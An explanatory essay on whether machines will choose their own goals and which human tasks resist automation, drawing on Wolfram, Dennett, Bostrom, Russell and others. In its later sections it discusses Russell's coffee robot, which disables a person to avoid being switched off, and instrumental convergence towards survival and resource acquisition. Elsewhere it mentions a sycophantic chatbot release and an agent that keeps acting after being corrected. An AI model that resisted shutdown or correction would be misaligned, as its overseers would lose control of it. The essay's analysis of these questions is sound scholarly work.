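# Whether machines that choose their own goals are inevitable, and which human tasks should not be automated

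## What would it mean for a machine to choose its own goals?

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without a person steering it, as a robot vacuum cleaner or a driverless taxi does. Philosophers use the word for something more demanding, the capacity to choose one's own goals. This difference raises the questions of whether machines will become autonomous in the philosophers' sense, and whether some tasks should stay with people even when machines do them well. The questions overlap because choosing goals is itself a task that people do.

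The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and entrepreneur who created the calculating software Mathematica, by email for *Polymath Stephen Wolfram Defends His Computational Theory of Everything*. Horgan asked whether autonomous machines that choose their own goals are inevitable, and whether humans do anything that machines cannot, or should not, take over. Wolfram (2017) reprinted his answer in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* under the date March 8.

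Wolfram began with a falling rock, which can be described as following a law of motion or as achieving the "goal" of a state with lower potential energy. Machines and brains can be described in the same two ways, and people prefer to talk about goals when the rules are complicated and the goal is simple. Wolfram did call it inevitable that future machines will operate in ways nobody can immediately foresee, which already happens with every software bug. His one-sentence answer to the question of which human tasks should not be automated was that the main human activity nobody can meaningfully automate is "to decide what we ultimately want to do". This fits his description of technology in *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, in which people have goals and machines execute them.

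Wolfram treated Horgan's first question as a question about description. That approach addresses whether a machine has goals, but choosing goals is about where they came from.

### Describing a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had worked out the point about description decades earlier. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes systems whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He later called this way of predicting the intentional stance and distinguished it from two others. In the physical stance, one predicts a thing's behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of physics; *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives a rock sliding down a slope as a case where this works best. In the design stance, one ignores the physics and relies on what the thing is for, as people do with an alarm clock. In the intentional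 stance, one asks what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do.

Treating a machine as if it had goals can help us predict what it will do. A human playing against a chess program cannot trace its circuits during the game, and reading its code would hardly help. But the player can predict many of its moves by assuming that it "wants" to win and "sees" the obvious threats. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that Dennett applies the term to any object whose behaviour becomes usefully predictable once we suppose it to be rational, whether or not it *really* has beliefs.

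The rock does badly by this standard. Saying it seeks lower ground adds nothing to what the laws of motion predict, and sometimes gives a worse prediction. A rock that lands on a ledge stops there, well above the valley floor, whereas a robot heading for the valley would go round the ledge. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build a similar test into what they call functional agency. The system must act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. On their account, a thermostat fails because its response to a temperature threshold is fixed, while a driverless car passes to a fair degree.

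Many readers find Dennett's criterion too generous, since it seems to make a system's goals depend on the observer. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) keeps Dennett's method but treats a successful explanation by beliefs and desires as evidence that the system really is an agent, much as the success of explanations by gravity is evidence that gravity exists. For him, a belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a target state or a ranking of such states. A critic can reply that a language model (a system trained to predict text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) gives inconsistent answers to differently worded prompts, and so may have no stable inner states that could serve as beliefs or desires. List discusses this objection and sides with philosophers who regard it as largely an empirical matter.

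On either reading, it makes sense to say that a machine has a goal. But the intentional stance doesn't explain where the goal came from. A chess program plays to win because programmers built it to, and an opponent would make the same predictions if the program had arrived at that aim by itself.

### Goals, capability and autonomy

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines a goal as a state of affairs to bring about in the environment. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to reach another goal. A *self-chosen goal* is a final goal that the agent itself adopted or revised and that nobody assigned to it. If a driverless taxi decides to avoid the motorway in order to get its passenger to the airport, avoiding the motorway is not a self-chosen goal, even though nobody assigned it, because it is only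 instrumental.

*Capability* is how well a system reaches whatever goal it has, and it is easily confused with autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, separates the two by treating capability as performance on evaluations and autonomy as independence from the user. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction in the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain in which linked companies order stock from one another. They gave the AI agents in the game an autonomy score and compared it with each company's costs. The link was weak, and more autonomy helped companies upstream but harmed those downstream, nearer the customer. One simulated supply chain is thin evidence for a general claim, but the result counts against the assumption that more autonomy means better performance.

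*Operational autonomy* means choosing the steps towards an assigned goal without human help, while *full autonomy* means deciding one's own final goals. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thinks a machine could reach full autonomy. Miehling and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between autonomy in means and the stronger autonomy in ends, and they claim only autonomy in means for the systems they describe. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe say in *Autonomy* that independence comes in degrees, whereas an agent either can generate its own goals or cannot.

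An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes many actions in sequence, through software or machines, to complete a task. It needs only operational autonomy. The literature uses terms for autonomy inconsistently. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but by its definition these are agents that work with no user involvement, which is different from choosing their own final goals. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a set of experiments on how people assign causal responsibility, "self-directedness" covers both being free from outside control and generating one's own goals. A headline about an "autonomous agent" may therefore refer to an agent that works without human involvement or to one that chooses its own goals.

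### Five steps from means to ends

Several cases fall between choosing a supplier and choosing a purpose. The scale below orders them by how much the machine decides for itself.

| Step | What the machine settles | What people have already settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The means to a given goal | The goal, and often the permitted methods |
| 2 | Subgoals on the way to a given goal | The goal |
| 3 | What a vaguely worded goal amounts to | The wording, and the intention behind it |
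| 4 | New tasks that serve a built-in motive | The motive |
| 5 | Its own final goals, adopted or revised | At most a starting point |

Suppose the director of a university laboratory gives an AI agent access to the lab's accounts and ordering system. At step 1, the director asks for the usual reagents at the lowest price from three approved suppliers. The agent compares quotes, splits the order and times the delivery, so it chooses only the means to a goal the director set.

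At step 2 the director asks the agent to cut annual spending by a tenth. No one has told it how, so it sorts the accounts by size and chooses two subgoals, a cheaper service contract for the microscopes and fewer duplicate orders. Both are instrumental goals, so the agent would drop the first if changing the contract saved nothing.

At step 3 the request is "make the lab cheaper to run", with no figure or deadline, so the agent has to decide what counts as cheaper. It could look at this year's invoices or at costs over five years, and it could ignore the hours that staff lose when a cheap centrifuge breaks down. Cancelling an expensive experiment would satisfy the literal request but probably infuriate the director. The agent has a good deal of discretion, but it is still trying to work out somebody else's goal.

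At step 4, the agent sets its own tasks without being asked. The developer has given it a standing motive to reduce waste, and it looks for work that serves that motive. It finds two half-empty freezers and decides to merge their contents. A month later it turns to the heating. The director may never have thought of either task, but both come from a motive that the developer built in and the agent has no means of questioning.

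At step 5 the agent stops treating low cost as its goal. For example, it might come to value preserving the laboratory's tissue samples for their own sake, and buy a new freezer even though this raises costs and serves no instruction. If it bought the freezer because lost samples are expensive to replace, it would still be choosing a means of keeping costs low.

An observer often cannot tell from behaviour alone which of these has happened. An agent that suddenly spends money on freezers may have been interpreting a vague request and concluded that the director cares about the samples. In that case, a plain correction should change what it does. If it understood the correction and carried on, that would be some evidence of a goal of its own, though a software fault or a conflicting instruction from the developer could have the same effect. Surprising behaviour is even weaker evidence, because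 Wolfram's unforeseeable machines could surprise their owners every day without leaving step 1.

Existing scales for AI agents mostly stop short of the last two steps. Trumpler and colleagues, adapting several earlier frameworks, describe levels at which the agent takes over execution, then forming tasks, then breaking down goals, and finally interpreting goals. The human still owns the goal at every level. On tasks that arise from a machine's own motive, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that current systems still formulate goals largely within particular domains and lack the intrinsic drives that open-ended exploration would require.

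### Where a present-day agent's aims come from

Most AI agents now in use have a language model at their core, and their aims have four main sources. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting it until it predicts well how passages continue. At this stage the model picks up patterns from an enormous number of human aims, but no single aim of its own. This is why nobody has to teach the laboratory's agent what a budget is or why people dislike overspending.

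The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the results, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent that keeps searching for a cheaper contract after two failed attempts probably learned that persistence at this stage. The developer's standing instructions, often called a system prompt, come next. The software gives them to the model before anything the user types, and they might forbid the agent to spend money without approval. The user's request comes last and is the only one of the four that mentions this laboratory's costs.

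*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper, updated July 2026) describes the goals of these systems as "mostly specified exogenously", meaning that they come mostly from the people operating the systems. The systems can choose their own subgoals and plans. Present agents are therefore mainly at steps 1 and 2, and partly at step 3 when a request is loose.

However, a goal that comes from outside a machine is not always one its developers intended. Chai and Railton mention a release of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew after a change meant to make its answers more agreeable had made them sycophantic. No one had asked for this, but the system had not chosen it either. Evidence that a machine pursues something its developers never wanted is therefore not enough to conclude that the machine chose it.

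### When would a goal be the machine's own?

One of the most cited answers in computer science comes from Luck and d'Inverno, who sort everything into objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object becomes an agent when it serves some goal, so even a cup is your agent for storing coffee when it holds your coffee. If agents get their goals from other agents, they argue, the chain must begin with autonomous agents, which are agents that have *motivations*. These are desires or preferences that give rise to goals and do not themselves derive from further goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal that it may produce.

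Their example is a factory robot with three motivations. Achievement means fitting tyres to cars, hunger means keeping its power up, and self-preservation means avoiding breakdowns. When its battery runs low, the robot switches its goal from fitting tyres to recharging without being told. The robot is autonomous by the 1995 definition, but it is at step 4 on the five-step scale because its builders supplied all three motivations and it cannot replace them. So someone who says that machines already generate their own goals and someone who denies that any machine chooses its goals can both be right.

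Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree: representing its surroundings, having goals, forming expectations about the value of its options, deciding, planning and monitoring itself, learning, and exercising all of these without outside control. A sponge larva swimming towards light scores low on this profile, and a robot vacuum cleaner scores differently. The advantage over Luck and d'Inverno's account is that no one has to decide whether the vacuum cleaner "is" an agent. The drawback is that a system could score high on all seven capacities even if all its final goals came from a customer. Chai and Railton recognise this, and note that agency does not require goals to come from outside, since humans and other animals revise their ends as well as their plans.

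The more recent *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over its pursuit of its goals, wherever those goals came from. A laboratory agent that only buys reagents acts on delegation while the director can still overrule it, but it becomes autonomous if its owner, who wrote its goals, gives up all power to revoke them. This may well be the more useful definition for questions of control and liability, but it answers a different question from Horgan's, because a machine can meet it without having chosen anything.

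Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, object from the opposite side that a machine that merely sets its own agenda is independent, not autonomous. Following Kant, they hold that an autonomous action must be explainable by coherent reasons, and that reasons are coherent only if the agent could accept everyone acting on them. They conclude that a truly autonomous machine could not behave unethically. This conclusion depends on the Kantian premise, which many philosophers reject. Their definition also makes good conduct part of what "autonomous" means, so a machine with terrible final goals of its own would need another name. Full autonomy as defined above does not require the goals to be good.

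Even humans may not reach step 5. People get their aims from their genes, parents and society, so no human would have a self-chosen goal if such a goal had to be free of outside causes. List makes a parallel point about free will. A judge who holds someone responsible for breaking a contract does not require that the person controlled everything that formed their character. A workable standard for goals has to be similarly modest, and can consider how a goal changed. If an engineer retrains the laboratory's agent to value the tissue samples, its final goal has changed, but the agent didn't choose the new one. If the agent instead comes to value them by weighing what it has learned on the job against the target it was given, it has chosen the goal in about the same sense that a person would, even though training shaped how it weighs them.

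## Can deciding what to want be automated?

Wolfram gave Horgan one sentence about the activity that nobody can meaningfully automate. He makes most of his argument for it in a 2016 conversation for the website Edge and in an essay he wrote after ChatGPT's release.

### Wolfram's argument from history

In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) claims that a computational system, once started, just follows its rules. ChatGPT can continue almost any text plausibly, but someone has to write the prompt. Since the rules don't determine which of the many things the system could do is worth doing, Wolfram concludes that this direction has to come from outside the system.

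Wolfram thinks intelligence alone would not give a machine goals of its own. He bases this on his principle of computational equivalence, a conjecture that nearly all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can carry out equally sophisticated computations, whether they are brains, clouds or very short programs. If it is right, brains contain no special ingredient that produces purposes.

In the Edge conversation, Wolfram compares a box holding a trillion uploaded human minds with a rock. Electrons do elaborate things inside both, but he thinks the activity in the box differs because it comes from the history of human civilisation, while the rock's comes from geology. Human goals likewise come from biological evolution and culture. A person from a thousand years ago would find it bizarre to walk on a treadmill for an hour, because the reasons for doing so depend on modern ideas about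 health and lifespan. Wolfram adds that only those who belong to this history can truly take part in it. A computer that thinks as well as any brain would therefore still lack our purposes.

### Why the choices never run out

Wolfram thinks that even if people told their machines everything they wanted, once and for all, they would soon have to choose again because of *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result faster than by running it step by step.

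Many processes can be predicted without working through every step, as when astronomers calculate where a planet will be in the distant future. But imagine rows of black and white cells, where a simple rule fixes the colour of each cell from the cells just above it. For some rules of this kind, the only known way to find the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row is to work out all the rows before it. Some features may still be predictable, such as the leftmost cell always being black. Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility.

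Wolfram believes that irreducible processes are common in nature and in society, so no arrangement stays as its designers left it. When people networked their computers, for instance, they created security problems that nobody had automated a response to. Technology and science can also go in infinitely many directions, and no machine has the resources to explore them all. Wolfram argues that someone or something must choose among them, and that no theory can derive the right choice. People choose by drawing on their history.

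The laboratory agent from the previous section could face such a choice. Suppose it has automated purchasing, and a new instrument then lets the laboratory study either of two diseases at the same cost. The agent could work out which project would produce more publications and which would help more patients. But it could not work out which of those results the laboratory ought to care about unless someone had already given it a standard for comparing them.

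Wolfram concludes more than this part of his argument supports. Irreducibility limits prediction, which is a reason to expect surprises and new decisions, but it doesn't follow that a human has to make those decisions. If no right answer exists, a machine could choose by tossing a coin or by following preferences acquired in training, and nobody could show that it had chosen incorrectly. Wolfram himself says only that people get to define what happens next *if* they are involved.

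Wolfram also expects people to give up much of their everyday choosing. In the 2016 conversation, he predicts that AI systems will know people's histories well enough to suggest what to order from a menu and what to say to a new acquaintance, and that most people will go along because the advice will be good. He compares this to following a car's navigation system, which once led him onto a pier in Boston Harbor. The AI systems would base their suggestions on the person's own past, so the goals might still be human ones, but the person would do very little of the deciding.

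### Two exceptions

Wolfram allows two cases in which a machine would not have to get its goals from people in this way. One is an artificial human. He thinks engineers would have to copy everything relevant about a brain, and the copy would also have to move around, be mortal and share other features of human life. If engineers managed all of this, the result would have human goals by definition.

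The other is a "civilization of AIs", in which many systems interact for long enough to build up their own web of history. Wolfram doubts that people could still describe what these systems were doing in terms of recognisable goals, except loosely, as when someone says that the weather has a mind of its own. He makes a similar point about uploaded minds, whose activities would make sense to them but might not to us.

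On this account, an ordinary digital machine lacks a suitable history, and biology matters only as part of one. This makes it hard to say how much history would be enough. A language model has not lived through human history, but developers train it on an enormous written record of it. Wolfram himself suspects that AI systems could pick up a "drive to win", which he traces to biological evolution, by observing human behaviour. If machines can acquire a competitive drive this way, they can get motives from human history without belonging to it.

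### Three conclusions that people run together

Wolfram's argument does not prove that machines cannot have goals, although he says in the Edge conversation that an AI on its own doesn't have one. A chess program already has the goal of winning in Dennett's sense. Any purposes that Wolfram's AI civilisation developed would also count as purposes, even if no human could recognise them.

The argument better supports a weaker conclusion, that machines' goals would differ from ours. If human goals depend on hunger, mortality and a particular culture, a machine without these has no obvious reason to arrive at the same goals. That doesn't show it would have no goals, since an octopus also has no obvious reason to share ours and still wants things.

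A further conclusion is that any goal a machine had would come from outside it. This is true of a machine whose builders set its goal or trained it in. On Wolfram's own account, it is also true of people, so an external origin cannot by itself rule out a self-chosen goal. Wolfram accepts a similar point about free will. An AI's behaviour can go irreducibly beyond what its programmer defined, and he thinks the same mechanism gives humans what we call free will. He argues that anyone who holds humans responsible for their actions on this basis should be ready to hold AIs responsible too.

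Unlike evolution, which had no intentions, a company trains a machine for a purpose and can retrain it when it misbehaves. But parents have intentions too, and a child raised to run the family farm can still become a dentist. The power to retrain a machine gives the company control over its goals, but that doesn't settle whether the machine could revise them if left alone.

### Wiener against Samuel

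In 1960, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued about machines' purposes in the journal *Science*. Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel had written a famous checkers program at IBM.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in. His main evidence was checkers programs that learn. A simple program scores each possible move on factors such as the pieces gained and their mobility, and gives each factor a fixed weight. A learning program scores moves the same way, but it periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to the games it won, and uses those from then on. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours, such programs could clearly outplay their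 programmers. He concluded that their makers no longer had fully effective control over them.

Wiener worried that a machine might act faster than people could understand it. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum productivity may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before learning that the factory should have stopped production six months earlier. If people can't intervene in time, he warned, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

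Samuel replied that September. In the extract printed in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he maintains that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He argues that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

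Both men were right about checkers. The program exceeded its maker by finding weights that nobody had given it. But it looked for those weights to win, and Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are what the previous section called instrumental goals. The machine in Wiener's bottle factory also carries out a purpose its owner chose, though the owner chose badly.

Samuel held the same view two decades later. Commenting on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) quoted with approval its claim that the danger of machines came from human stupidity and not from "an independent will and purpose". He acknowledged that Wiener had based this claim on computers being much simpler than brains, and that the gap had since narrowed. This weakened Wiener's reason for the claim, but Samuel still thought the claim was right.

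Samuel's alternatives also leave out tendencies that come from training, which are now common. A language model's developers do not write down most of its tendencies or the rules for deriving them. The sycophantic version of ChatGPT behaved in a way that nobody intended, without any magic. Samuel's other option, that people are as mechanical as machines, is roughly what Wolfram believes about brains, although he does not infer that the will is an illusion. Samuel's dilemma poses little difficulty for someone who shares that view.

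### Refusal as the test of agency

Another way to defend a human role is to ask what a system can do, instead of where its goals came from. Fernandez Macias (2026), in a working paper for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides human labour into *operational* and *agentic* components. Operational labour means carrying out steps that someone could specify in advance, while agentic labour means interpreting situations, exercising judgement, adapting and innovating. A technician supplies operational labour when she weighs samples according to a protocol, and agentic labour when she notices that a sample looks wrong and abandons the protocol.

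Fernandez Macias argues that machines can replace only the operational component of work. Whether a job can be automated therefore depends on how employers have organised it, rather than on the content of its tasks. His historical example is Taylorism, a system of management that broke skilled work into prescribed, timed movements. Managers typically took the judgement out of a job before they introduced machines. He regards AI's agency as simulated, even though AI appears to exercise judgement and so seems to be an exception. He argues that a system with genuine agency could refuse and resist, as human workers can.

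This test still works even though human goals came from outside, since a worker who learned from her parents to turn down unsafe jobs can still turn them down. The harder problem is deciding what counts as refusal. Chatbots often decline requests, such as those for help building a weapon, because developers trained them to. Counting these refusals would make the test too easy to pass. But if a refusal counts only when it comes from the machine's own goals, we need to know whether the machine has such goals before we can apply the test. A more useful test would be whether the system refuses in ways nobody trained it to and continues to refuse after a clear correction.

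He concludes that AI cannot fully replace human labour while retaining its productive value. This depends on simulated judgement being worth less than real judgement, but a hospital would lose no output if a simulation's diagnoses were as good as its doctors'. The thesis is also hard to refute, because whenever a job is automated, a defender can say that employers must already have removed the agency from it.

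The test also does not rule out machines with real agency in the future. Wiener expected machines to become less obedient as they improved. He compared them to clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman owners, and concluded that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. If he and Fernandez Macias are both right, an employer who wanted a machine with genuine judgement would have to accept that it might refuse orders.

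Some sociologists would reject the contrast between real and simulated agency. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to things, rather than a property inside an individual that we could locate and measure. This status varies with the observer and the social or legal setting. They cite a study in which some people who had talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. They consider the common claim that AI systems have "increasing agency" ill-defined, because agency is not a quantity that can increase. They add that such talk is convenient for companies, which can blame the "agent" they built for the harm it causes.

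This is a good objection to any single scale of agency. Chai and Railton's profile partly avoids it, though they still treat the seven capacities as belonging to the individual system. The objection is weaker against narrower claims. Two observers can disagree about whether a purchasing system is an agent and still agree on how long it worked without help, or whether it kept buying freezers after the director told it to stop.

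### When the target forms during the work

Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Boundaries of Automation* that even a machine with perfect judgement might need a person if the person's standard of success did not yet exist. They accept that people may also stay involved because AI makes mistakes or because people value taking part, but their main argument is based on *target emergence*. They use "target" to mean whatever determines what counts as success or improvement in a task. In some tasks, the target is incomplete at the start and forms as a person reacts to drafts.

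For example, a designer might have to produce the screen for a railway ticket machine. She initially prefers minimalism and gives appearance 80 per cent of the weight and legibility 20 per cent. An AI system shows her two drafts. She rates the sparse one 9 out of 10 for appearance and 3 for legibility. She rates the plainer one, which has large labels, 6 for appearance and 8 for legibility. With her weights, the sparse draft scores 7.8 and the plainer one scores 6.4.

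She asks for wider margins, which changes the draft, and then for rough versions in grey before any in colour, which changes the procedure. Neither request changes her goal. Then she puts the two drafts side by side and imagines a traveller with poor eyesight and three minutes to catch a train. She changes the standard she uses to combine the drafts' scores, giving legibility 70 per cent of the weight. With the same scores, the plainer draft now wins by 7.4 to 4.8.

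Fourati and colleagues express the difference in a formula. Conventional optimisation fixes a target, G₀, at the start and improves the drafts against it. With target emergence, the target in the next round is Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ), where Hₜ is the whole history of the interaction up to round t and Φ is the process that updates the target. In the example, G is the pair of weights. Samuel's checkers program also changed its weights, but it fitted them to a record of wins and losses. The designer has no such record because her weights define a win.

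They distinguish three ways a target can emerge. A target is *revealed* if the designer already cared most about legibility and the drafts helped her say so. It is *refined* if she started with a vague wish for a usable screen and turned it into something definite, such as large labels and few steps. It is *constituted* if seeing the drafts replaced one standard with another. The argument is strongest for constituted targets, since a machine good at reading people could discover a preference that already existed. But the designer's behaviour could look the same in all three cases, and she may not know which one occurred.

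One objection is that a better AI system could predict where she will end up and deliver that design on the first day. Fourati and colleagues reply with the example of someone who asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop but would come to want a warm neighbourhood café after seeing many pictures. If the system produces the café at once, the person may reject it, because they have not made the comparisons that would have made it appealing. They add that prediction gets harder with every round. If a system had a 90 per cent chance of predicting each round correctly, independently of the others, it would have about a 12 per cent chance of predicting twenty in a row. In some projects the target may never settle, so there would be no endpoint to predict.

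The reply is convincing about the café but still allows a great deal of automation. A system doesn't need to predict every round, because many different sequences of drafts could lead the designer to the same screen. If it could work out which two drafts would change her mind, it could show her only those. She would still take part, but for ten minutes instead of two weeks. Fourati and colleagues also don't object to automating the rest of a job once the target is stable.

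The point about outside origins does not refute their theory, because the theory does not require a target to start inside the person, and the AI system's drafts help to shape it. However, they limit the theory to targets grounded in a human participant's own evaluations, so it is not surprising that a human is necessary. The formula itself does not require one. An AI system that produced drafts, compared them and revised its own weights would also have a target that depended on its history. The theory therefore gives a reason to think that such a target would not be the designer's, but leaves open whether machines can form targets.

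Even the designer's final goal may not have changed. She wanted to make a good ticket screen before she saw the drafts, and she still does, but her idea of a good one has changed. A machine that changed in the same way would be at step 3 of the five-step scale, working out what a loosely worded request means.

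## Does greater capability bring goals with it?

Wolfram argues that a machine's goals depend on its history. A more popular view is that they depend on its intelligence, so that a clever enough machine would start to want things for itself. Boudry (2026) observes in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* that many science-fiction nightmares involve machines that acquire a humanlike will to live and won't let anyone turn them off. Some of those who take this danger most seriously agree with some who dismiss it that intelligence by itself produces no particular final goal.

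### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) sets out and defends the standard version of the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system with great skill of this kind could use it to cure diseases or to calculate the decimals of pi for ever.

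Bostrom acknowledges that a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that could modify itself and badly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. His thesis concerns what is possible in principle, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give an intelligent machine whatever goal they liked. He thinks a simple goal such as calculating pi would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

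Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent being would not necessarily discover what is really worth doing and then do it. David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act would support this, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. An agent, he argues, might have a desire strong enough to override anything it came to believe about right and wrong. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit considers him irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a machine could be superb at finding means to its ends and lack whatever further faculty would make it respond to moral facts.

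The case for catastrophic danger from AI usually combines the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only this narrow, instrumental intelligence, with a prediction that machines will far exceed human intelligence and escape our control. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the prediction concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes reflecting on whether a goal is worth pursuing. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

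One reply is that instrumental skill alone could be dangerous. A machine that was better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering could defeat them without asking whether its goal was worthwhile. It could also ask and ignore the answer, as someone can lose an argument about eating meat and keep eating it. But Müller and Cannon are right that the orthogonality thesis supports only a limited conclusion. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a machine that can reflect on its goals might be much more likely to end up with some than with others.

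### One premise and two conclusions

The psychologist Steven Pinker uses the same premise to reassure people. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. In humans, reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because our intelligence evolved through natural selection, a competitive process that machines designed by people have not gone through.

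The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (*Scientific American*, September 2019). They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Orangutans, for example, are highly intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that machine intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

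Bostrom draws the opposite lesson, that if intelligence brings no particular goal, nobody can assume a very intelligent machine will be benevolent, curious or modest in what it takes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a machine that someone asks to cure cancer as fast as possible. The machine aims neither to harm the patients nor to protect them. In the passage that Thorstad (2026) quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, it gives every living person several tumours because that is the quickest way to test its millions of candidate drugs.

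Both conclusions follow from the premise, and they are compatible, because a machine could lack both the wish to dominate people and any concern for their welfare. But the argument from evolution is weaker if machines can pick up a drive to win from people, as Wolfram suspected.

Pinker also calls examples like Russell's self-refuting, because he says they require an AI clever enough to rewire brains yet so stupid that it wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. This is hard to reconcile with his own premise, since a machine can have the skill to work out what people meant without having the goal of respecting it. The machine in Russell's example could correctly infer that nobody wanted tumours and still pursue the quickest cure.

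Thorstad has a better version of the argument. Examples like Russell's were most plausible when developers had to write a machine's goal as a simple formula, but language models already show a good deal of moral understanding. He gave GPT-4o, which is far from the best model, the sole aim of curing cancer quickly and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused at once and gave sensible moral reasons. If developers can train a system to act on its understanding of a request, greater capability will help it at step 3 of the five-step scale, where it must work out what somebody else wants. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with access to a laboratory, but it does show that a system need not interpret a badly worded goal literally.

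### The coffee robot

LeCun and Russell argued about this publicly soon after the *Scientific American* article appeared. The Next Web (2019) reported the dispute and Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee. Russell models the robot's situation as a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The robot's only reward comes from delivering the coffee. A person nearby might switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button that disables the person.

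Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch the robot off. If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect 0.99 points. If it presses the button, it gets 1 point for certain, so pressing is the best policy. This requires no survival instinct or hatred of people, and it holds for any nonzero chance of being switched off.

LeCun replied that the robot would lose its reason to stay on as soon as it had delivered the coffee. He also said that engineers would have to be unbelievably stupid to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, and compared this to building a car without brakes. If something still went wrong, he said, they could change the objective, which is easier than changing a person's character through laws and schooling. They could also build a second machine solely to stop the first. Zador added that attacking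 humans is risky for any robot that isn't omnipotent, because people might retaliate.

In the example, a penalty of more than 0.01 points for pressing the button would protect the person. But if the chance of being switched off rose to 20 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 0.2. The engineers need to think of the button and then set a penalty large enough for situations they haven't seen. Russell pointed out that people already get this wrong, as Facebook, LeCun's employer, did when it built a system to maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had since changed the objective, which is how people normally deal with bad side effects.

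The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the discussion, worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave less time for correction. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting machines' values right, but that Russell was not.

Russell was right that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without an instinct to do so, and LeCun was right that other parts of its objective can outweigh that reason. LeCun's further claim that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones is harder to defend. The orangutans he cited show only that some intelligent animals don't seek dominance. An instrumental goal is as strong as the final goal makes it, and a robot whose only final goal is to fetch coffee has no reason to limit what it does to protect itself.

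People still make this argument. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience that chatbots want to survive as people do. When the article's writer asked him whether the chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, he argued from what any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals would realise.

### Why agents with different goals might want the same things

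In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems would probably have several "basic drives". Bostrom quotes his definition of these as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom agrees with the idea but finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. For example, most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

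His own version is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. He discusses five of them: surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

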